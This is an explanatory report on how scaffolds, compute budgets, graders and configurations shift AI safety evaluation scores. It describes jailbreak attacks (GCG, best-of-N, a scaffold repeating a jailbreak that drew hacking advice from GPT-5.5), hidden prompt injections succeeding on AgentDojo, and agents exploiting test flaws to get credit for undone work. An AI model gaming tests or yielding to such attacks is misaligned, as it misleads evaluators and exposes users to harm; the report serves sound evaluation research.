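### When a weak scaffold hides a danger

Some safety tests ask whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. A low score on these tests suggests the model is safe, so anything that holds the model back makes it look safer. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and "under-elicitation" to mean falling short of that. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

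The scaffold can noticeably affect how well a model performs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. One reason is memory, since a long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some scaffolds handle this by compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction.

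A well-known product isn't always the stronger scaffold, though. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks the model has a given chance of completing. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial coding agents with METR's own scaffolds, one of which is a plain ReAct loop. Neither product gave a longer time horizon, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

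The computing budget can matter more than the scaffold. Evaluators usually set this budget in tokens and stop the agent when it reaches the limit. Suppose two models attempt the same ten hacking tasks. Model A can solve six, using 1 million tokens for each. Model B can solve eight, but two of these take 5 million tokens each and one takes 20 million.

| Token limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
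| 2.5 million | 60% | 50% |
| 10 million | 60% | 70% |
| 50 million | 60% | 80% |

An evaluator who tested at the lowest limit would conclude that A is the more dangerous model, even though B is more dangerous when used by anyone who can pay for more computing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how token limits affect results on its own hacking tests. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, for an 80% chance of success, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete one exercise, an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In an earlier study of two such exercises, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This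 improvement required no special skill from the person running the agent.

A low token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

More inference compute doesn't improve scores on every task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on five benchmarks with one ReAct-style scaffold that let them keep submitting new answers, and added earlier results from two sets of hacking tests. Larger compute budgets raised scores a lot on hacking, mathematics and some programming tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an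 agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and does little when feedback is weak or absent.

A generous test can also overstate a danger. In the hacking tests, the scaffold gave the agent feedback on whether it had succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer would usually find that out anyway, but a person working on a harmful chemical might not know for weeks whether an answer was right. Agents can also exploit flaws in a test to get credit for work they haven't done. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate dropped to about 6 hours when METR disallowed successes gained this way.

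### Choosing a scaffold for the question

OpenAI recommends choosing the set-up according to the claim that the test is meant to support:

| Claim | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|
| A model can or cannot do a dangerous task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model is more capable than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance |
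| Safeguards withstand attack | The strongest realistic attack, including any scaffold the attacker would build |

AISI tracks time horizons with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, though it knows this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed on so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limited test is useful for comparing models, but a low score on it is poor evidence that a model is safe to release. OpenAI recommends reporting a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

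OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to include at least one run in Codex, its coding agent, because many users will use the models that way. It also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. That seems harder to justify, because a scaffold designed around one company's models could favour them.

Tests of safeguards also need to include the kind of scaffold an attacker would use. AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5 with a scaffold, built using Codex, that inserted the same jailbreak into each step of a conversation. OpenAI reports that this drew out forbidden hacking advice for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed in the requests would probably have rated the safeguards much more highly.

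Faulty infrastructure can also hide an ability, as may have happened in the government institutes' joint computer-security tests. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that after METR moved to new test software and added tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Changing the infrastructure therefore doesn't have to disrupt the results if evaluators rerun the models and check. Refusals need a similar check, because a model that declines a hacking task may still be able to do it.

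It is less clear which scaffold to use when testing whether a model would misbehave of its own accord, for example by deceiving its user. The strongest scaffold shows what a model can do, but not necessarily how it will behave in an ordinary product. OpenAI leaves this question open, and points out that a scaffold that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of misbehaviour evaluators need to look for.

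## How much of a safety score comes from the grader?

The grader can account for much of a safety score, especially when few outputs are harmful. When researchers ran eight graders on identical outputs from two models, the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Graders differ partly because they make mistakes and partly because they apply different definitions of harm. Evaluators can correct for mistakes if they have enough human labels, but those labels also depend on the chosen definition of harm.

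### Four kinds of grader

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see what harmful behaviour it will produce. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which report an attack success rate. To decide what counts as a success, 39 of the papers use trained classifiers, 35 use judge models, 14 use keyword rules and 13 use people, often in combination. (Multiple-choice items need none of these.)

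A keyword rule counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, and as a successful attack otherwise. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "I cannot", "unethical", "never" and "is not". Full instructions for breaking into a car would count as a refusal if they included the advice never to force the lock. An obvious joke would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases.

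Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, so its errors depend on the categories and the kind of text in those examples. OpenAI's Moderation classifier has no category for misinformation and often misses fake news. It also receives the reply without the request, and flags some refusals just because they mention bombs. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language, but it missed all 48 replies that a person had labelled harmful, because harmful instructions are usually worded politely.

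A judge model is a general language model that follows written grading instructions, which range from a one-line request for a harm rating to a rubric with many rules. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, reports refusal results graded by another model. The choice of judge affects the score even when the instructions stay the same. *MUSE* (2026) gave two judges the same 190 replies and the same prompt. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the replies as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. In all 14 cases where they disagreed about compliance, only GPT-4o applied the label, so the gap reflects a consistent difference in strictness. The wording of the instructions also affects the score, as the near-tripling of DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate showed.

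Human graders are slow and expensive, and they can only judge what they know about. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can program may be able to tell whether malicious code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

Graders of any kind can also differ on whether a harmful reply has to be usable or only willing. In the human guideline in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the standard depends on how serious the request is. For weapons or hacking, a reply counts as harmful if it gives steps towards the goal, even if they don't work. For fake news, it counts only if the text could plausibly cause harm.

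Companies may use their own rules to define what counts as safe. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI adds that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so these scores generally aren't directly comparable with those in its earlier reports.

### Eight graders on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks. The first attack, GCG, uses a search algorithm to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply, and adds it to the request. The second alters the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies to GCG without seeing the graders' verdicts, and found 48 harmful. The four judges in the table are all GPT-4o with different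 instructions.

| Grader | Attack success, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 3 | Harmful replies missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Keyword rule | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
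| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Percent agreement is a poor measure of a grader when almost all replies are safe, because two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human grader on 92.3% of the replies. The human labeled 4.6% of them harmful and the classifier 5.6%, and two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (92.3 − 90.3) / (100 − 90.3), or about 0.21.

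The total can also be right when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. The judge with the 1–5 scale missed 16 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones, so it reported 48 successes, the same number as the human. A developer who used its verdicts to find and fix harmful replies would have missed a third of them.

The human labels show little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and six of the eight graders put them within one point of each other. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more vulnerable because it missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look more vulnerable because it flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies that the human considered safe, 32 of which contained a refusal phrase. Two papers that each used a different one of these classifiers could have reached opposite conclusions about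 which model is more vulnerable.

The evidence for this reversal is stronger for OpenAI Moderation than for HarmBench. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation gap is still statistically significant, but the HarmBench gap, 23 replies against 10, no longer is. All the human labels come from one person, and both models are several generations old.

Larger differences remained when the grader changed. The second attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the grader. A reader can therefore trust that one of these attacks is much stronger, but not that one of these models is 3 points safer.

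A judge that gives a rating also needs a cutoff for what counts as harmful. On the 1–5 scale, the success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only ratings of 5 did. The cutoff hardly mattered for the 0–10 judge because most of its ratings were near 0 or 10.

Readers often can't tell which definition of harm a published rate is based on. Of the 76 papers, 23 give no definition and only 5 develop their own. Most of the others take one from earlier work or leave the definition to the grading model.

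### Most of the errors are in the hard cases

All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, mainly because most of the replies were easy to recognise as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) focused on harder cases. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways, kept only the outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average these graders did only slightly better than chance.

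The selection left out nearly all the plain refusals, so this doesn't mean half of all automated verdicts are wrong. The four graders were specialised models from 2024, and a stronger general model with a good rubric may do better. The best judge in the previous table made 17 errors in total, so it was wrong on at most 17 of the 112 replies that divided the graders.

Judge errors on hard cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts. The "best-of-N" attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. Suppose a model always responds safely, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. Over 100 independent attempts, the judge has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of recording at least one success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected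 for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the judges were each right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. A fair comparison needs the same definition of success, population of requests and way of combining repeated attempts. The grading also has to be valid for every system and attack in the comparison.

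A high attack success rate is weak evidence about a model's safety if the requests are not clearly harmful or against policy. One large study used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one that would clearly break it if fulfilled.

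Repeated attempts can have an even larger effect. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success against the same model is 40% over 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% over 50. An attacker can try 50 times, so 92% may be the more useful figure, but it isn't comparable with another model's rate from a single attempt.

An evaluator can't convert one kind of rate into the other either, unless the chance of success is known for each request. In this invented example, both models have the same success rate on a single attempt:

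| Attempts per request | Model A: 5% chance on every request | Model B: 50% chance on one request in ten, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack many more attempts than another. The paper introducing the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation took 392 replies to each request, using 49 decoding settings, and kept the most harmful-looking one, while GCG got a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

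The original study concluded that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies at each setting and found that the single-attempt success rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts did rise with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

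They also sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in the original study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that developers of a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the original request.

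Even if everything else matches, the judge's errors can create a difference between equally safe systems. For single attempts, the expected result is:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each give harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful replies it catches, is 90% for both. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe replies and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses the dangerous topic at length before declining.

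| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Safe replies that it wrongly flags | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| **Reported attack success rate** | **13.5%** | **22.5%** |

A judge can make two equally safe systems appear to differ even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate of harmful replies is 50% for both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

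A judge's error rate can depend on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack. A string of nonsense characters may cause a model to produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance.

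### How a keyword rule changed one study's findings

Gringras first graded replies to XSTest and OR-Bench with a keyword rule, contrary to his published plan, and later regraded them with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Over 11,622 replies, the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35. Had he kept the keyword rule, four of his five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. The rule flagged 39.3% of the intermediate calls inside the scaffolds as leaking information, while the judge flagged only 4.4%. The measured change in how DeepSeek V3.2 handled borderline requests was −14.2 points with the rule and +3.6 with the judge. The rule tended to misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance. The fifth finding, a drop in needless refusals under map-reduce, held up with both methods, at about 15 points with the rule and 14 with the judge.

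Gringras also had GPT-5.2 regrade a sample of about 50 responses per benchmark. Its kappa with the original grades was 0.93 on BBQ, 0.95 on TruthfulQA and 0.78 on sycophancy, but only 0.49 on XSTest and OR-Bench. The first three benchmarks have answer keys, but on XSTest and OR-Bench the grader has to decide what counts as a refusal. Agreement on those two was higher in a larger check, in which Claude Opus 4.6 regraded a sample of the replies and had a kappa of 0.86 with Gemini over 3,451 grades. The small sample contained more long replies than usual, which may have made it harder to grade. Neither check shows that the judges were right, because both compare one model's grades with another's.

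A bug in the code that extracted answers from replies had a larger effect than most of the real differences in the study. If the code found no clearly marked answer, it took the first standalone capital letter, so it read a reply that began "I can determine that" as option I. One agent framework tended to produce long replies and another single letters, so the bug affected them differently, and their scores on factual questions about AI were 48 percentage points apart. When Gringras restricted the code to letters that were actual options, the gap shrank to 15 points. This was a side test with no safety content, but the same line of code could have distorted a safety score just as much.

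### Correcting for a judge's errors

If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can work backwards from the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that researchers also use for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in terms of the two rates in the example above:

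true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the first model, this gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%. For the second, it gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), which is also 10%, so the false difference between the models disappears.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled, and a small set of labels leaves those estimates very uncertain. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15 of 100 safe replies from the second model. Its real false-positive rate could easily be 10% or 20%, which would put the corrected harm rate at about 16% or 4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this uncertainty in the margin of error. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set first to see which further labels would help most. When harm is rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate,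 so labelling more safe replies helps more than labelling more harmful ones.

The correction can make a comparison worse if the evaluator measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another. If the evaluator labels replies from the first model only, the correction uses a false-positive rate of 5% for both. The second model's corrected rate is then (22.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 20.6%. The false gap between the models grows from 9 points to 10.6.

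*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this error grows as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. That difference is 0.85 for a judge that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, and zero for a judge that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the equivalent difference was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one such comparison, the shared correction identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. These tests used answers that people can check against a key, so there is little reason to expect judges of harm to be more consistent.

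Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. It adjusts the harm rate in the human-labelled sample based on how the judge's verdicts differ between that sample and the full set. It generally needs labelled replies from every model being compared, which costs more. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend checking the judge separately for each model and attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In the example, the judge flags 22.5% of the second model's replies and 40% of those are harmful, so the corrected rate is 9%. This method needs labels only for flagged replies, but it leaves out harmful replies that the judge didn't flag, so the result is one point below the true rate of 10%.

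### When people disagree about harm

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. This assumes that people either agree or have already settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues state openly. But people often disagree on questions of harm.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 prompt-reply pairs. They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66, and the judge model agreed with one of them more closely than they agreed with each other. The judge would therefore look more accurate when validated against that person's labels than against the other's.

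The two people disagreed on 78 pairs, and the effect on the score depends on the direction of those disagreements. If one of them was stricter every time, their harm rates would differ by 7.4 percentage points. If each was stricter half the time, their rates would be the same, but they would still disagree about which replies need fixing.

Graders can disagree even when they have written rules. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each item with the relevant safety rule in front of them. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall but only 72.6% of the time on replies, which the developers had written to be borderline. Models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

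Disagreement was greater still in *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.31 and disagreed on 143 of 525 replies. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in experience rather than carelessness, because each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own disability. A majority vote among people without that experience could settle the disputes consistently and still miss real harm.

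An evaluator can at least show how much a score depends on the disputed replies. In *DisaBench*, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 replies, and counting all of these as harmful would give a harm rate 27.2 percentage points higher than counting them all as safe. *DisaBench* reports results both for the 382 replies on which the annotators agreed and for all 525 after the disputes were settled. The 382 leave out many of the hardest cases, while the results for all 525 depend on who settled the disputes.

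## Can scores that shift this much still rank systems or support a pass mark?

Safety scores can usually separate a very safe system from a very unsafe one, but they often can't rank systems that are close together. When researchers tested small language models under 48 reasonable configurations of a truthfulness benchmark, one model beat another in 23 and lost in nearly all the others. Similarly, a system that scores near a pass mark can pass under one configuration and fail under another. Evaluators can still make sound decisions if they choose in advance how to deal with the variation, but regulators, developers and buyers need different rules.

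### Three models in up to 48 configurations

Li and colleagues compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They ran TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest in all 48 valid combinations of template, decoding setting, number of solved examples and scoring route. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by the probability route, so they ran it in 12 combinations. The total was 204 configurations per model, or 612 scores. Each benchmark used a fixed set of about 295 questions, so none of the variation comes from the choice of questions. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA still ranged from 14% to 69% across its 48 combinations.

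Such a range wouldn't affect a ranking if every model's score moved together. To check, Li and colleagues took each pair of models and counted the configurations in which A scored higher and those in which B did:

reversal rate = smaller of the two counts / number of configurations

A rate of 0 means that one model never beats the other, and 0.5 means an even split. For one pair on TruthfulQA, the smaller count was 23 of 48 configurations, a rate of 0.479. If a coin toss had decided each configuration, the smaller count would have averaged about 21.

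The table shows the highest reversal rate for any pair of models, and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred at least once. The conventional settings leave out sampling at temperature 0.7 and the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, neither of which is standard on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reversal rate, all settings | Orderings | Reversal rate, conventional settings | Orderings |
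|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration. With conventional settings, five of the six rankings were possible. These counts include any ranking that occurs even once, so they make XSTest look less stable than it is. No pair of models on XSTest reversed order in more than 14 of the 48 configurations, fewer than on the other three benchmarks of that size.

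The reversal rate also counts a 0.3-point lead the same as a 30-point lead, so some reversals could disappear or change direction with different questions. Li and colleagues checked this by rerunning four TruthfulQA configurations on three random samples, each with 80% of the questions. Scores moved by less than 4 points and the order stayed the same, apart from one tie. This is a weak check because the samples overlap heavily.

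Larger models may be easier to rank on some of these benchmarks. In the follow-up, scores for larger versions of Qwen and Yi varied less than those for the smaller versions on XSTest, ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs, but not on TruthfulQA or BBQ. The ranking could still be unstable if the larger models also score closer to each other.

### Does the result come from mixing two measurements?

Li and colleagues recalculated the rates within each route because the text and probability routes could be seen as different tests, in which case a change of leader between them wouldn't be a real reversal.

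| Benchmark | Both routes | Text only | Probability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 |
| CrowS-Pairs | – | – | 0.250 |

The objection is partly right for TruthfulQA, where all 12 probability-based configurations ranked the models in the same order. But it doesn't explain the results for ToxiGen and XSTest, where the text route alone had a higher reversal rate than the two routes combined.

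The stable order on TruthfulQA isn't necessarily correct either. In the check with different question samples, the probability route ranked Mistral first and Yi last. The text route ranked Yi first with a minimal prompt and Mistral last with a detailed one. The probability route also has fewer ways to vary because it uses only greedy decoding.

### Large differences usually survive

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested a wider range of models. They sent the requests from five safety benchmarks to 13 open models and graded every reply with all five benchmarks' judges and rules. They excluded one judge from the rankings because it flagged nearly every reply as unsafe, which left 20 combinations of requests and judge. Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in all 20. Two models that other developers had modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe.

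Models in the middle of the rankings moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a model with extra training on finance, moved up to nine places. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found a similar pattern when it ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The average rank correlation between two wordings was 0.89. MiniMax stayed the safest model and DeepSeek V3 the least safe, even though DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate nearly tripled between wordings. Most rank reversals were among the other four models.

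Rankings are also more stable when fewer replies are ambiguous. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the ranking of small models on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench changed substantially depending on how the evaluator counted ambiguous replies. The ranking changed much less on Simple Safety Tests, which produced fewer ambiguous replies.

Even a large difference in scores may not carry over to another kind of risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. On AgentDojo, which tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, every attack on these two models succeeded. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Four random rankings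 would average 0.25, so these results give no sign of a general safety ranking. But the samples were small, about 50 items per model on most benchmarks. Also, a benchmark can't rank models that all score 100% on it.

### When two evaluators disagree about a pass

Li and colleagues also calculated how often two evaluators would reach opposite verdicts if each picked a different configuration at random. If there are n configurations and the model passes in a share p of them, the chance of disagreement is:

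2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

With a pass mark of 50%, Qwen passes TruthfulQA in 36 of the 48 configurations, or 75%. If two evaluators each choose a different configuration at random, the chance that the first passes Qwen and the second fails it is 36/48 × 12/47, or about 19%. The opposite result is equally likely, so they disagree about 38% of the time.

| Model and benchmark | Pass mark | Configurations that pass | Chance of disagreement |
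|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral on TruthfulQA | 50% | 24 of 48 | 51% |
| Qwen on TruthfulQA | 50% | 36 of 48 | 38% |
| Qwen on XSTest | 70% | 43 of 48 | 19% |
| Mistral on XSTest | 70% | 46 of 48 | 8% |

The same arithmetic applies to rankings. If one model leads in 34 configurations and the other in 14, as can happen on XSTest, two evaluators who pick different configurations at random will disagree about which model is better 42% of the time.

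Evaluators should report the share of configurations in which a model passes, as well as the chance that two randomly chosen configurations give different pass/fail results. That chance is 38% both for a model that passes in a quarter of configurations and for one that passes in three quarters.

Low disagreement can also mean that the mark is too easy or too hard. With a mark of 50%, all three models pass XSTest in every configuration, but each model's lowest score there is 50.5%, and the same is true on ToxiGen. This suggests that in some configurations the models gave almost every item the same answer, so a pass at 50% would mean very little.

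Evaluators don't choose at random, so the formula probably understates how often they agree when they use the same package and its default settings. It may overstate agreement between evaluators who use different packages, since the three-package comparison found gaps of over 20 points on two benchmarks.

### How much of a score carries over?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural tests, is a way to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions holds under other acceptable conditions. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to apply it to ratings by language models. The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as models, and which conditions could reasonably have been different, such as scaffolds and benchmarks. The evaluator then estimates how much of the variation in scores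 comes from each source.

A strict judge that lowers every model's score by 10 points doesn't change the ranking, but it can push models below a pass mark. A scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can change both. The theory therefore uses two kinds of error. Relative error includes only the variation that can change the order, while absolute error adds the shifts that affect every model equally. For rankings, the reliability coefficient is:

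G = variance between models / (variance between models + relative error variance)

Gringras calculated G for five models across four set-ups (direct prompting and the three scaffolds) and four benchmarks, and got 0.251. So only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflects differences that would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind.

In percentage points, his estimates imply that the models' lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 points for the relative error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that an evaluator can reliably detect between two systems:

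smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

With an error of 4.5 points, this comes to nearly 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the five models at 80.5%, and GPT-5.2 was second at 70.5%. This 10-point lead would therefore not be enough to conclude that Opus would stay ahead with other benchmarks and scaffolds.

However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average score could be nearly useless or quite reliable. The interval is wide mainly because there are only five models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that an evaluator can use tens of thousands of responses to estimate the error, but has only as many data points as systems tested to estimate how much systems differ. Gringras scored over 60,000 responses, and more responses from the same five models would hardly narrow the interval.

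The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a sixth model, and zero before Gringras removed faulty records. Each interval included zero. He concludes that a single average score isn't a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. The uncertainty supports that conclusion, but the study doesn't show that such averages are unreliable.

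If the estimate is roughly right, more benchmarks would help. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, which is still low for a decision about an individual model.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 overview of statistical guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. A buyer usually cares about the latter, because its customers won't ask the benchmark's questions.

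### Why a small share can hide a large shift

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in individual responses, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for only 0.5%. Map-reduce still lowered the average safety rate by 7.3 points, so the scaffold's small share of the variation doesn't mean that scaffolds hardly matter.

The safety rates in the four set-ups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance between them is about 0.0009. Each response is scored 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), so when about 74% are safe, the total variance is about 0.19. The scaffold therefore accounts for roughly 0.5% of the total variance (0.0009 / 0.19). Any factor that moves the safety rate by a few points will account for a tiny share, because most of the variance is between individual responses.

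An average share also leaves out effects that cancel out, such as the opposite effects of map-reduce on the sycophancy scores of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The largest difference between scaffolds for one model on one benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA.

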